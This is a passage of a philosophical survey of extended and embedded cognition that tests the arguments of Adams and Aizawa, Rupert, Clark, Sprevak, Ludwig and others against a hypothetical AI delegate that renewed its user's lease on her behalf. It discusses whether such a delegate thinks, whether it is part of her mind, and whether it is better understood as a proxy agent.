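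Adams and Maher agree that coupling is not enough. A bungee jumper is tightly coupled to his cord, but none of his thinking takes place in it. They propose that a system has non-derived content only if it takes responsibility for getting things right. Otto does this when he goes to 11 East 53rd Street, finds no museum there, telephones to ask, and changes "East" to "West" in his notebook. He does it again when he notices that the notes he makes while drunk are unreliable and changes how he takes notes. If a tremor made all his writing illegible, he might have to give up the notebook. *Extended cognition and constitution* (2014) also appeals to norms to supply what coupling lacks, and argues that the charge of fallacy can be met where cognitive norms govern how a person handles outside things.

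### Can anyone say what cognition is?

Shapiro once doubted that the debate needed a mark of the cognitive, but he changed his mind. He argues that we need one just as we need some idea of what distinguishes living things from others before we can say whether there is life on Mars. But he thinks the mark that Adams and Aizawa propose has a problem, because there is no accepted theory of how anything comes to have non-derived content. On the right theory, if there is one, some notebooks may have such content, or the difference between derived and non-derived content may be a matter of degree. He also suspects that philosophers will have to settle much of the question by argument, in which case it is odd to call it an empirical fact that non-derived content occurs only in nervous systems.

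Piredda objects to Adams and Aizawa's other condition because she thinks they treat what is typical of human cognition as required for cognition. People can usually hold five to seven letters in short-term memory, but an animal that could hold two or twenty would still have a memory.

Facchin, in *Why can't we say what cognition is*, goes further and argues that nobody can give a mark at present, though he allows that this could change. The everyday idea of cognition doesn't help, because people do not share one. In a 2005 survey he cites, 44% of Swiss respondents thought robots were genuinely intelligent and 56% thought they were not. A scientific definition would have to come from cognitive science, which consists of rival traditions. Some define cognition as the manipulation of symbols, others as the activity of a self-organising system or as a kind of prediction. Some say it requires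 representations and others deny this. These definitions contradict each other, so they cannot all be partly right, and the traditions also disagree about which findings count as evidence.

If he is right, nobody can yet exclude the delegate by showing that it lacks the mark, and defenders can't establish that what it does for Ruth is cognitive. As a fallback, Aizawa doesn't much mind whether we call brain processes "cognitive", provided some kind of process typically occurs in the brain and does not typically extend into the world. That seems sensible, but it depends on the claim that brains and machines work very differently, and the evidence he and Adams gave for that claim is less convincing now than when they gave it.

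### What language models change

In their 2010 chapter, Adams and Aizawa listed devices that process information, including DVD players, mobile phones, digital cameras and personal computers. They wrote that the brain processes information by different principles, and that this is why it can process language, recognise faces in varying conditions and enable people to drive, while the devices cannot. Machines can now do all three. People can use phones and personal computers to reach programs that converse fluently, and Ruth's friends cannot tell her delegate's letters from hers.

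So we no longer have this evidence, but the conclusion it supported may still be true. If one thing can do something another can't, they probably work differently, but things that do the same job may also work quite differently. Adams and Aizawa give an example. People used to watch the doorway while a garage door closed, to make sure it did not hit anyone. Now a beam of light crosses the opening, and the door goes back up if something breaks the beam. Both methods keep the door from closing on people, but nobody thinks the beam and its detector work like human vision. Likewise, a good letter from the delegate does not show that it writes letters the way Ruth does.

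Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether the behaviour of language models comes partly from processing representations, as in biological cognition, or entirely from memorisation and a kind of table lookup. He treats this as a question about which algorithm the models carry out. Adams and Aizawa need an answer at that level, and lists of what machines can and cannot do will not provide one.

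Even detailed comparisons might not settle the matter. If Ruth's delegate recalled every item on a long shopping list equally well, it would differ from human memory, but Wheeler and Piredda would both say that memory does not require human quirks. If it tended to lose items from the middle of the list, it might do so for reasons unrelated to why people forget them. The argument from different principles therefore holds only as a claim that some differences matter more than others, and deciding which ones matter again requires the mark of the cognitive.

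Adams and Aizawa also argued that tools are too varied for any science to cover brains and tools together. String, rocks and DVD players, for example, have no principles of operation in common. This argument is weaker against delegates, because language models resemble one another far more than string resembles a DVD player. Psychologists could study people who have such delegates without having to study every other kind of tool. Adams and Aizawa could answer that engineers may replace the whole design next year, whereas biology limits how much brains can vary. Even if that showed that "AI delegate" does not name a natural kind, the delegate Ruth has now could still be thinking.

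### Do a model's states mean anything by themselves?

The delegate keeps notes in English, such as "Ruth does not travel in winter", and these have derived content just as Otto's notebook does. But nobody assigned meanings to the delegate's internal states, which are the patterns of numbers that its language model computes while it compares a lower rent with a longer commitment.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues with a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and altering that representation changed the model's behaviour. Gurnee and Tegmark found representations of space and time in the Llama-2 models. But the survey warns that a match between internal states and some feature of the world does not prove that the model represents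 that feature. Different models can have similarly structured internal states without being sensitive to the same property of their inputs.

Adams and Aizawa's point about the overlapping circles helps the case for the delegate. Researchers can pick out a model's internal states far more easily than anyone can pick out patterns of neurons, but they investigate what those states correspond to rather than deciding it by agreement. If a mental picture can depend historically on a convention without having conventional content, then it seems a model's internal states can too, so learning from human writing need not make all of a model's content derived. This does not show that the states have any content, since a tree's rings also match its age without any convention, yet they are not thoughts about its age.

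Recent writers disagree about what more is needed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses theories on which a state's content depends on its function. It argues that learning, as well as evolution, can give a state a function, provided the state reliably helps to guide successful behaviour. If only evolution could do so, language models would have no content. On the paper's view, some of the delegate's states probably have non-derived content, since it has learned from feedback and some of them presumably help it to get leases renewed. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) is more sceptical. It treats language models' states as statistical encodings of their training text, and finds the evidence consistent with their being tuned to regularities in that text and not to content. It does not try to prove that they lack content.

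Others ask for more than a useful internal map. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) holds that a state is about something only if that thing is presented to a subject, so the Othello model's board would not be enough. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) grants that models have rich internal representations but denies that they have unified beliefs or intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a model's words mean nothing because it lacks the intentions that would give them meaning. That claim applies to the delegate's letters, but the delegate's internal states might still have content. At the other extreme, *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) rejects the distinction between original and derived content for brains and machines alike. It attributes intentionality to any system with a finite structure that produces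 correct answers across a domain, and says current language models qualify.

There is no consensus here, and the theories differ so much that another experiment like the one on Othello is unlikely to produce one. Aizawa says that a theory on which ordinary notebook entries had non-derived content would nearly refute itself, but he doesn't say this about machines. He and Adams say that their view allows machines to have non-derived content, and Aizawa thinks we must judge each external object separately. So someone could accept their whole theory and still conclude that Ruth's delegate thinks.

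### A dilemma about the lease

Suppose first that the delegate has no non-derived content. Adams and Aizawa would then exclude it because of its nature, and Clark would reply that a part of a cognitive system need not have such content. His reply works for the delegate's record of Ruth's resolution. When she looks up what she decided about winter travel, her brain supplies the non-derived content, as Otto's does when he reads his notebook. But her brain contributed nothing while the delegate was renewing the lease, so if the delegate's own states had only derived content, the whole process did too. Clark's defense of the notebook relies on Otto reading it and then acting, whereas Ruth did her reading after the delegate had acted.

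Suppose instead that the delegate does have non-derived content and works in whatever way thinking requires. Then real thinking went into choosing a two-year lease, but it is unclear why that thinking should be Ruth's. Her sister's memories have non-derived content if anything does, and no one takes them for Ruth's. Shapiro mentions in passing that cognitive processes may take place in a PDA, a handheld electronic organiser, and says that if they do, they belong to the PDA and not to its user. He gives no argument for this, and it may not always be true, since something that thinks might also be part of a larger thinker. But someone who holds that the delegate is part of Ruth would have to show that this is such a case.

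This makes progress in AI less helpful to defenders than they might expect. As a delegate's claim to be thinking gets stronger, it becomes less like a notebook and more like Ruth's sister, who is a separate person.

Clark directs a defender to the delegate's connections with Ruth. If a thing's nature can only make it fit to be part of some mind, then its connections must settle whose mind it belongs to. The lease does badly on Clark's own conditions, because Ruth had never considered how long it should be and accepted the result only afterwards. The answer given by Adams and Maher's test depends on how errors are corrected. If Ruth found out that the long lease was a mistake and taught the delegate to weigh such things differently, one could say that the pair had corrected itself, as Otto does with his notebook. But if the delegate noticed by itself that rents had fallen, revised its method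 and mentioned the change in the next summary, it would be taking responsibility for its own errors, which is some reason to regard it as a separate mind. Other philosophers would rather experiment, by altering the delegate to see what changes in the activity of the whole, and altering that activity to see what changes in the delegate.

Facchin's doubts may be a good reason to stop arguing about whether the delegate is cognitive, but they do not resolve this difficulty for defenders, because people can disagree about whose decision the lease was without having a definition of cognition.

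## Rupert: dependence explains the same facts more simply

Rupert can largely do without a mark of the cognitive. In his 2004 article, he avoids Adams and Aizawa's distinction between derived and non-derived content, because he thinks calling a notebook's content derived begs the question unless one first applies the existing theories of content to it. He argues instead that embedded cognition, the view that people depend heavily on things that remain outside their minds, gives psychologists better explanations because it explains what extended cognition explains while assuming less.

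### Needing to know about a thing

Some philosophers argue that a person's surroundings are part of her thinking because nobody can fully understand how she thinks without studying them. Rupert's comparison with the German economy and the invasion of Poland shows that this does not follow. He then considers repairing the argument with the premise that we should study a thing and something it is related to as a single system whenever the relation matters enough to our understanding of that thing. This leaves open how much the relation must matter, and when one system ends and another begins. Some answers would give a huge number of systems, many lasting only moments, while others might give only one, since everything is related to everything else.

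To understand why Ruth lives where she does, we need to know about her delegate, but also about her landlord and rents in her city. And to understand why the delegate refuses invitations every January, we need to know about Ruth, but that is no reason to call her part of the delegate.

Rupert finds the same slide in Daniel Dennett's remarks about elderly people who manage at home but not in an institution. Dennett explains that their homes are full of landmarks and reminders that help them keep up their habits of self-care. Rupert considers this a sensible embedded explanation. Dennett then adds that moving them out of their homes separates them from large parts of their minds, but the explanation works just as well without that claim.

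### Counting systems

Rupert prefers the embedded view mainly because of conservatism, the principle that, other things being equal, we should choose the theory that requires us to revise less of what we already accept. Rupert (2019) gives a fuller version of the argument in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, with an "at least one" step and an "at most one" step.

Psychologists have found stable patterns by studying the same people across many tasks and materials. Examples include research on how people process stories and on the illusory truth effect, in which people become more inclined to believe a statement after meeting it repeatedly. These successes would be mysterious unless each person had at least one fairly stable cognitive system inside the skin. Rupert cautions that this does not yet show that there are no other cognitive systems.

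Once we accept the inner system, we should explain as much as we reasonably can with it. For example, a Scrabble player might shuffle the tiles on her rack to help herself see words. An embedded model of her play includes her inner system, the tiles, and the looking and moving that connect them. An extended model includes all of that and adds the claim that the whole collection is a further cognitive system. Since that claim explains nothing more about her play, Rupert concludes that we should accept at most one system, the inner one.

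A psychologist could likewise describe how Ruth wrote to her brother by describing Ruth, the delegate and the six rounds of drafts they exchanged. Someone who regards the pair as a single mind would need the same description and predict the same letter.

But the delegate may be a thinker, whereas Scrabble tiles are not. Simplicity is a reason not to count Ruth and the delegate together as an additional mind, but it isn't a reason to deny that the delegate has a mind of its own. There might be two minds, Ruth's and the delegate's.

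Rupert also admits that whatever makes the inner system cognitive might be true of some larger system, and then we would have to accept that system as cognitive too. His argument only counts against introducing a new kind of system, held together in a different way, to explain facts that the inner system already explains. His own test for what holds a cognitive system together is based on which mechanisms tend to work together across many kinds of task.

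In the 2004 article he offers another reason for starting with the organism. Developmental psychologists want to know how a child acquires skills that she will use for decades, but she does not keep the things she practises on. An adult no longer walks on the floor she learned to walk on, so it makes little sense to treat the floor as part of the system that learned. The argument seems right about Ruth, who could write and bargain before she had a delegate. It is much weaker for a person whose delegate has been present throughout her development. That delegate might still be a succession of different models that share a set of records, and then we would have to ask whether any single thing had been there all along.

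### Directory assistance

Rupert's most telling example for delegates is an old telephone service. Otto can ring an operator who will look up any listed number. The operator is a constant in his life and easy to reach. When Otto needs a number, he accepts the operator's answer without question and acts on it. So the service meets all of Clark and Chalmers's trust-and-glue conditions except past endorsement. If those other conditions were enough, Otto would have a true belief about the number of everyone in the directory, as long as he remembered how to reach the operator. Rupert finds this absurd, and it is hard to disagree.

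The obvious remedy is to require past conscious endorsement, since Otto has never consciously considered most of these numbers. Rupert argues that this requirement would weaken the case for extended cognition. People acquire many ordinary beliefs without consciously endorsing them, so it would be arbitrary to demand endorsement only of beliefs stored outside the head. The requirement would also undermine the defenders' reason for extending the mind, which was that the boundary between organism and world has no special importance. Conscious endorsement, Rupert assumes, takes place inside the organism. If an entry in the notebook becomes Otto's belief only after an inner conscious subject has approved it, the boundary is very important, and it seems natural to say that the subject uses the notebook as a tool.

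A defender can reply that extended cognition only requires some parts of the mind to be external, and that the inner parts may still be in charge. Rupert grants that this is consistent but thinks it leaves little reason to prefer the extended view. He may be dismissing the reply too quickly. In some countries a bill needs the monarch's assent to become law, yet parliament is still part of the legislature. One part of a system can have authority over the others without turning them into tools. So the dilemma alone does not refute extended cognition, and Rupert needs conservatism to complete his argument.

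Rupert also considers two substitutes for endorsement. Clark had suggested that the resource must be tailored to the person. Rupert imagines Otto as a king who orders his subjects to compile a telephone directory for his personal use, which surely would not give him beliefs about everyone in it. William Lycan suggested to Rupert that the person must have caused the external record to exist. Rupert answers that someone can create an enormous database with one keystroke, and adds in passing, in a 2004 footnote, that a search program working from personalised inputs might have gathered the data from the internet. This describes much of what Ruth's delegate does. She sets it going and it tailors what it gathers to her, yet she has never seen most of the material. If we also require her to have grasped what the material means, we are again relying on something that happens inside her.

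A delegate that can answer almost any question makes the problem much bigger. If belief doesn't require past endorsement, Ruth already believes whatever the delegate would tell her about inheritance law in Portugal or the opening hours of every dentist in the country. The directory contained each number before Otto rang, but the delegate works out many of its answers only when Ruth asks, and a slightly different question might produce a different answer. If she would accept either, she would seem to hold contradictory beliefs on a subject she has never thought about.

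A defender could count something as Ruth's belief only if the delegate has it on file and she has endorsed it, which would keep her in charge of what she believes. But this test would include her resolution about winter travel and exclude the judgment behind the two-year lease.

Gertler (2007), in *Overextending the mind?*, escapes the dilemma differently, by accepting that Otto's notebook plays a role relevantly like that of stored memory and concluding that neither belongs to the mind. She holds that the mind consists only of the attitudes and experiences a person is having at the time. On her view, Ruth's resolution is not part of her mind while she is thinking about something else, whether it is stored in her brain or in the delegate's files. This treats brain and delegate equally, but it doesn't help defenders of delegates, because everything the delegate does while Ruth is busy elsewhere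 falls outside her mind.

### Memories and records

Clark and Chalmers also argued that if we use "belief" broadly enough to cover Otto, the word picks out something closer to a natural kind, a category useful in scientific explanations. Rupert (2013), in *Memory, Natural Kinds, and Cognitive Extension*, restates his earlier reply as a dilemma. Notebooks don't have memory if we define it by the detailed properties that psychologists study, but a definition loose enough to include them explains very little. He complains that some critics noticed only the point about detailed properties.

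Most of the evidence about details is in the 2004 article. In experiments on interference, people memorise pairs of names, such as those of married couples. The experimenter then shuffles the pairs and asks the participants to learn the new ones. They learn these significantly more slowly than they learned the first list. Having learned that John was married to Sally, they find it hard to block out that link and connect him with Mary. Someone with a notepad would write down the second list and read from it. She might lose the list, but there is no reason to expect people to lose lists as often as they forget names.

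Rupert's other main example is the generation effect. Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower (1969) had one group of participants read sentences linking pairs of words, such as "The cow chased the ball", and had another group make up their own. When later shown "cow" and asked for the other word, those who had made up their own sentences did significantly better. Rupert imagines writing both kinds of sentence in notebooks and letting everyone look up the answers. He expects no difference, since everyone can read. He uses the effect to answer a defender who says that the line between inner and outer matters only when something breaks down, since nothing has broken down when people remember better because they made up their own sentences.

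His third example is conversation, where each speaker in a long discussion must keep track of what everyone has said so far. Someone who tried to do this on paper would spend the whole time writing and turning pages. Rupert cites Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch's theory that a few cues in short-term memory give quick access to much larger structures in long-term memory. This would help explain how some chess grandmasters can play up to thirty blindfold games at once. The contrast with notebooks is convincing, but it does not apply well to AI. A delegate that listened through an earpiece might follow the discussion as quickly as Ruth does and remind her what her brother had said ten minutes earlier.

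A looser definition might say that someone remembers whatever he has some kind of access to. Rupert describes a man who lives in a library and so, in this sense, knows everything in its books. To explain his behavior, we would have to mention that he looks things up in the stacks rather than recalling them. After that, adding that he "knows" it all tells us almost nothing. The same goes for Ruth, who may answer a question instantly at her desk but be unable to answer it at a dinner where she has left her phone in her coat.

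### A delegate that forgets what its principal forgets

Suppose engineers trained a delegate to imitate Ruth's memory as well as her prose. It would confuse John's first wife with his second about as often as she does, and would remember a link between two words better if it had made up the link itself. Rupert anticipated this kind of case. He says that someone might build an external store that behaves like human memory, though he suspects he shouldn't concede even that. He would then ask why these patterns are unavoidable when people rely on their own memories but optional when they rely on external ones.

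This question works against a delegate that only copies the pattern of Ruth's mistakes. Such a delegate could hold a perfect record of both marriages and give the wrong name whenever it predicted that Ruth would. The question would have less force if the errors came from how the delegate stored the names, and less still if nobody had designed them in and they had appeared as the system learned. It is also unclear whether it matters so much that the errors are optional. If a drug could stop old associations from interfering with new ones, a person who took it would still be remembering things.

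So a delegate of this sort could perhaps escape the argument from detailed differences. But that would show only that its memory was of the same kind as Ruth's. Her sister's memory is also of that kind, and it is not part of Ruth. The imitation would also defeat much of the purpose of a delegate, since one reason to trust it with a calendar is that it does not forget as its owner does.

### Clark's reply

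Clark (2007), in *Curing Cognitive Hiccups*, argues that the embedded view itself risks hiding something valuable. He replies to the point about differences by asking whether we would deny thought to aliens because their nervous systems look unlike ours. Rupert also worries that psychologists would lose sight of the lasting individual. Clark answers that the brain does all the cognitive work most of the time, and that researchers can cope with cases in which outside resources temporarily contribute.

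*Curing Cognitive Hiccups* draws on an experiment in which people programmed a video recorder. Sometimes they could see the information they needed, sometimes they had to remove a barrier to see it, and sometimes they tried to rely on memory. They tended to use whatever mixture of looking and remembering took the least time. *Curing Cognitive Hiccups* takes this to support the idea that problem-solving does not favour resources inside the head. Clark accepts that the brain has a crucial role in recruiting outside resources, but says that the processing then runs through the whole assembly. He argues that the embedded view blurs these two stages, and concludes that human cognition is centred on the organism but not confined to it.

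In *Extended cognition and the priority of cognitive systems*, Rupert disputes this use of Wayne Gray and colleagues' research. The finding seems compatible with both views. A cook may tear a loaf by hand or reach for a knife, whichever is quicker, without the knife becoming part of the cook. Clark's description also fits Ruth's letter better than her lease. She turned to the delegate for help with the letter, but her brain did not call on it when the lease was about to expire.

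Clark excludes some outside influences, such as raindrops on a window that prompt a thought about poetry, because they aren't part of a system that anyone selected or maintains to support better thinking. A delegate easily passes this test, but directory assistance does too, which suggests that the test is too weak.

### Sprevak and the right level of detail

Mark Sprevak thinks Rupert looks at people in too much detail. Otto went to 53rd Street because he wanted to see the exhibition and believed the museum was there, and the same explanation works for Inga. Clark and Chalmers had made a similar point about Scrabble, saying it would be needlessly complex to explain a player's choice of words through internal processes and a long series of inputs and actions. So both sides claim to have the simpler theory. Rupert judges simplicity by the number of systems in a theory, whereas Sprevak, Clark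 and Chalmers care more about how briefly it can explain what someone did.

Sprevak also relies on the common intuition, set out by Wheeler (2015) in *A Tale of Two Dilemmas*, that a Martian could have a mind even if its reaction times, its learning and the way its pain fades were all unlike ours. Functionalists who accept this must describe mental states broadly enough to include the Martian. Sprevak argues that on any description that broad, some human minds already extend into the world, so functionalism and Rupert's position cannot both be true.

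Rupert answers that hardly any research in cognitive science explains behaviour through beliefs and desires as broad as Otto's. He also points out that an embedded explanation can be just as broad. For example, Otto wanted to go to the museum, saw the address in his notes, and so came to believe that it was on 53rd Street. Rupert says that when two broad explanations fit equally well and a more detailed model accounts for more of the behaviour, we should base our view of what exists on the detailed model. Nearly all the detailed models distinguish a lasting inner architecture from the temporary things it works with. He also accepts the surprising conclusion that, if the mechanisms behind the Martian's behaviour are too different for scientists to model by adjusting and extending their models of human memory, the Martian does not have memories in the sense that matters to science.

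Wheeler replies that some detailed kinds may extend beyond the body. On William Bechtel's account, people can do formal proofs and mathematics partly because networks in the brain interact with symbols on paper. Wheeler thinks the brain and the symbols together can count as one symbol-processing system, of the kind classical computational psychologists had placed in the head. But Bechtel seems to locate the thinking inside the skin. If they can accept the same account of how people do proofs but disagree about which part of it is cognitive, detailed models don't always settle the question as Rupert hopes.

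Rupert's reply to Sprevak is strong as a claim about cognitive science, but questions about agency usually arise at Sprevak's level, that of everyday explanation. If Ruth's brother asks why she renewed her lease, he doesn't want a model of her working memory. *Mixed‐resource modeling meets the philosophy of mind* challenges the idea that everyday explanations form a level of their own, arguing that successful models combine resources from every scale and discipline. But even if we keep to that level, it gives little support to the claim that the delegate is part of Ruth. The answer "She wanted to stay for two years" is simple but false, because she had never thought about it. "Her delegate judged that two years was best, and she lets it handle such things" is true and nearly as simple.

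### What the pair does that neither does alone

The conservatism argument assumes that treating Ruth and her delegate as one system would explain nothing extra. But Ruth might skim her weekly summary when she is tired and change nothing. The delegate would treat her silence as approval and decline slightly more on her behalf the next week. Over several years, her life would become steadily quieter. Studying Ruth or the delegate alone would reveal no tendency towards solitude, but the pair would have one.

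Rupert could accommodate this. He compares Otto, who records pairs of words in a notebook, with Sarah, who memorises them. When quizzed, Otto with his notebook will perform differently from Sarah. Rupert explains the difference by how Otto consults the notebook and what the notebook is like. In the same way, a psychologist who knew how Ruth reads when she is tired and how the delegate interprets silence could work out that her life would get quieter. That would explain the new regularity without positing a new mind.

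A different kind of regularity would be harder for Rupert to accommodate. Suppose that whenever the company changed the delegate, Ruth unknowingly adjusted her habits to compensate, and vice versa, so that the decisions made in her name stayed much the same. Suppose too that researchers could predict those decisions well from facts about the pair but poorly from separate models of its members. Extended cognition would then help explain the decisions, and the embedded view would no longer be preferable by default. Rupert himself says that research should ultimately decide the question, and that it is very hard to predict where science will go.

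Even so, better predictions might show only that the pair is a useful unit to study, as a market is. By Rupert's standard, the pair would count as a cognitive system only if it were integrated in the way that the system inside Ruth's skin is. Rupert (2019), in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, similarly asks what evidence would show that a group such as a court or company has mental states over and above those of its members. If Ruth and her delegate did form such a group, the mind that chose the lease might be the pair's. Ruth would be a member of the pair, much as a judge can be a member of a court without having read its ruling.

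## The view that the delegate is a second agent

A neighbour who heard about Ruth's lease would probably assume that somebody had arranged it for her, as a solicitor or a letting agent might have. On this view, a capable delegate is another agent acting in Ruth's name, rather than a part of her or a mere resource like a map.

Philosophers who wrote about notebooks mostly left other agents aside. Early in his 2004 article, Rupert limits his discussion to subjects that do not contain more than one mind. In Clark's later wording of the condition of automatic acceptance, a person does not usually scrutinize what the resource delivers critically, though she would scrutinize other people's opinions. This test is hard to apply to a resource that offers opinions. Ruth treats the delegate as a memory when she accepts without question what it tells her about her insurer's offer in March. If it told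 her to leave her husband, she would want to hear its reasons, as she would from an adviser.

Scrutiny alone does not prove there is a second mind. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* describes Dotto, who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees people's faces, even though the names are always right. His memory for names is presumably still part of his mind. So the fact that Ruth sometimes argues with her delegate is not enough to show that the delegate is a second agent.

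### Acting through someone else

In *Proxy Agency*, Ludwig (2017) explains how one person's act can count as another's. If a man gives someone a power of attorney to complete the sale of his house, and the attorney signs the documents, the man thereby sells the house. Nobody supposes that the attorney has become part of him. The two may have met only that week, so close coupling cannot explain why the attorney's act counts as his.

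Ludwig starts from what he calls status functions, which a thing can serve in dealings between people only because they accept that it does. Banknotes, royal seals and the king in chess all have status functions. Some of these functions belong to agents, such as judges and senators, who accept a role and carry it out by acting intentionally. A proxy is an agent with a role of this kind, and what it does in that role has a status too. If Ruth's delegate is an agent, she gave it such a role when she authorised it to manage her housing. Her landlord also had to accept the arrangement and recognise that the delegate was acting in that role when it agreed to his terms. Under these conditions, the delegate's agreement counts as Ruth's renewing her lease.

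Ludwig calls authorisation the key to the mechanism. In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez gives the example of someone who orders Brian to kill Scott. Brian acts because of the order, but the person who gave it does not kill Scott by proxy, because nobody can authorise a crime. Garcia-Godinez holds that the author of a proxy's action is whoever authorised it, not whoever performed it, but only if the action is within the power that the principal granted. So causing someone to act is not enough to make him a proxy, just as causing something to change is not enough to make it part of whatever changed it.

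Ludwig's account fits the lease unusually well, because it allows for proxies who use their own judgment. He says that if he lets someone invest his money as she thinks best, he counts as buying and selling stocks, and he is intentionally handling his investments through her. But he does not intentionally buy the particular stocks she picks. In the same way, Ruth renewed her lease, and perhaps she was intentionally managing her housing through the delegate, but she did not intentionally commit to two years. This seems more accurate than saying either that she chose the term or that she had nothing to do with it.

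Some things cannot be done by proxy. Ludwig points out that you cannot butter your bread by having someone else butter it, and that citizens do not vote on a bill when their representatives do. Ruth can renew a lease or decline an invitation through a delegate. It is less natural to say that she made up her mind about the length of the lease through the delegate, although a company can reach a decision through an officer authorized to make it.

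The account explains how the lease can be Ruth's even if the delegate is not part of her, which removes one reason for saying that it is. It does not establish that the delegate is an agent. A king's seal can commit the king if everyone accepts it, even though the seal decides nothing. Someone who doubts that a delegate can accept a role could treat its messages as elaborate seals. But somebody has to choose what to stamp with a seal, and only the delegate chose the two-year term.

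### Couples and crews

Two agents might still share a mind, or one might hold some of the other's beliefs. Clark and Chalmers say that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs could play the same role for the other as the notebook does for Otto. They also mention that a person's beliefs might be embodied in a secretary or an accountant. Gallagher goes further and suggests that cognitive processes can be constituted by social practices within institutions, and these might include the practices of leasing and contract that the delegate relied on.

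Clark and Chalmers's remark implies that a second agent could still contribute parts to someone else's mind. Ruth's husband might remember all the family birthdays for both of them and still be a separate person. The delegate's record of Ruth's resolutions could likewise be part of her memory even if the delegate is a separate agent. But the remark is about beliefs, and it would be a further step to say that when her husband chooses a birthday present without asking her, she has chosen it.

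Even the claim about beliefs has odd results. Gertler's draft *The Narrow Mind* gives Otto a twin, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease. The brothers share one notebook, and each trusts the other's entries as much as his own. If the notebook is part of both minds, the brothers share the very same beliefs, not just similar ones, and have equal access to them. This conflicts with the common idea that everyone has a special way of knowing his own mind. Suppose Ruth and her husband shared a delegate. Their minds would overlap if it was part of each of them, but not if it was a second agent acting for them both, as a family solicitor does.

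The main example of a group that thinks comes from Edwin Hutchins, who studied how a team navigates a large ship. Rupert reports that Hutchins treats the team as a single unit that remembers, perceives and entertains hypotheses, and that can be biased in weighing them. Hutchins also claims that the team often has a mental state that none of its members has. Rupert grants that groups may act as computational systems of a sort, but whether this amounts to thinking depends on whether groups have mental states at all, and he says that many people are rightly confused by that question. He would rather begin with individuals, who clearly have minds to study.

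Rupert's later draft on group minds examines an argument by Christian List. List says that our best theories of how firms behave in markets treat some firms as agents with beliefs and desires. He argues that we should accept that the things our best theories refer to exist, unless we have reason not to. We should therefore accept that these firms have beliefs and desires. Rupert replies that using the same word does not guarantee that we are talking about the same kind of thing. People call two different minerals "jade", for example. Groups do not date or raise children, so it would be unsurprising if what we call a firm's beliefs were quite unlike a person's.

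Rupert argues further from functionalism, which he and List both accept. A human belief belongs to a huge network that includes hope, fear, memory, perception and dreaming. A theory of how courts reach decisions describes nothing with that structure. List needs a description of belief that is detailed enough to explain what people do but loose enough to fit a court, and Rupert doubts that List has one. Rupert leaves open the possibility that groups have some other kind of cognition, though he is pessimistic about that too.

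This seems a good reply to the claim that courts have beliefs just like ours. It is less clear how well it answers the same claim about a pair in which one member is a person and the other can discuss anything she can. But even a successful theory of group minds would not make the delegate part of Ruth, just as a crew's knowing where its ship is would not make the other members part of the navigator.

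### Two simulated agents

In *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013) tried to answer the coupling-constitution objection with a computer model of two agents. Each agent is a disc on an empty plane. It has two motors and two sound sensors, and it emits a constant sound that the other can hear. The researchers bred the agents over many generations, favouring those that approached each other quickly and stayed close. They began with three artificial neurons per agent and then removed two. To their surprise, agents with one neuron each could still find each other by spiralling inwards until they collided.

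Each neuron follows this equation:

τ ds/dt = −s + wσ(s + θ) + I

Here s is the neuron's state, and τ sets how slowly that state changes. The number w is the strength of the neuron's connection to itself, θ is a constant, and σ converts the state into a firing rate between 0 and 1. The input from the sensors is I.

For an isolated neuron, the input I stays constant, so whether s rises or falls depends only on its present value. If s is rising when it passes 0.3, it will always rise at 0.3, so it can never fall back through that value. It therefore cannot oscillate, and in the isolated test it soon settled. When two agents interact, I depends on both agents' positions and orientations, which depend on what both neurons have been doing. The same value of s can then be followed by a rise at one moment and a fall at another.

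In the model, each neuron oscillated without exactly repeating itself. Froese and colleagues found that this activity was chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in starting conditions grow over time. They measured this growth with the largest Lyapunov exponent, which is positive for chaos. It was 0.091 for the interacting neuron and −0.414 for the isolated one. A smooth continuous system needs at least three dimensions to be chaotic, and an isolated neuron has only one.

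Froese and colleagues conclude that the interaction partly constitutes the neuron's activity and does not merely cause it. To avoid counting every influence as a part, they say a process belongs to a system only if it enables some other process in that system and some other process in the system enables it. A recorded sound played to an agent would fail this test, because nothing the agent did would affect the recording.

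One of the critics who made the charge of fallacy responded in a blog post with the same title, *The Dynamically Extended Mind* (2013), before he had read the paper. He wrote that wholes commonly have properties their parts lack, and that the charge applied to a particular kind of argument, not to extended cognition itself. Froese and colleagues had anticipated the point about wholes, so they looked for a new property in the neuron's own activity as well as in the pair.

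But Adams and Aizawa's thermostat is a counterexample to this step as well. The metal strip would not keep bending back and forth by itself, and it both affects the room and depends on it, yet the bending still happens in the strip. The simulation does establish that nobody can explain what the neuron is doing without describing the whole loop, but defenders of embedded cognition can accept that. And if the argument did make one agent part of the other, it would make Ruth as much a part of her delegate as it was of her.

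Froese and colleagues admit that the model is extremely simple and that they did not check how typical their result was. *Levels of Coupling in Dyadic Interaction* (Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and Froese 2020) later used agents with three neurons each, bred to have neural activity as varied as possible. Some evolved with a live partner, some with a recording of a partner's earlier behaviour, and some alone. Neural activity was most varied in the agents that evolved with a recording and least varied in the solitary ones, although the agents with a recording moved in more regular ways than those with a live partner. So at least in this model, rich inner activity did not require a partner that responded. If Ruth's thinking became richer in her delegate's company, that would be weak evidence that the two had merged, since a good novel might also enrich her thinking without responding to her.

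### Midtended cognition

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo introduce midtended cognition with a conversation. Someone at a conference says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but his writing is "too …", and cannot find the word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker adopts it. The colleague supplied a word for an opinion the speaker already held. Generative AI can now make such suggestions while a person writes or draws. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo compare it to clay that anticipates the potter's hands and begins to shape itself.

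They define midtention as what takes place when a generative system's contributions become constitutive of a person's intentional making of a product, and the person keeps some sense of agency or authorship over it. They distinguish the width of the system's integration with its user from its depth. Width is how much the system takes into account, from the last word typed up to everything the person has ever written and read. Depth is how finely the system's contributions interlock with the person's. At the shallow end, the system supplies a finished text or picture. Further down, it supplies single words or notes, and deeper still it would join in the movements of the hand or the activity of the brain.

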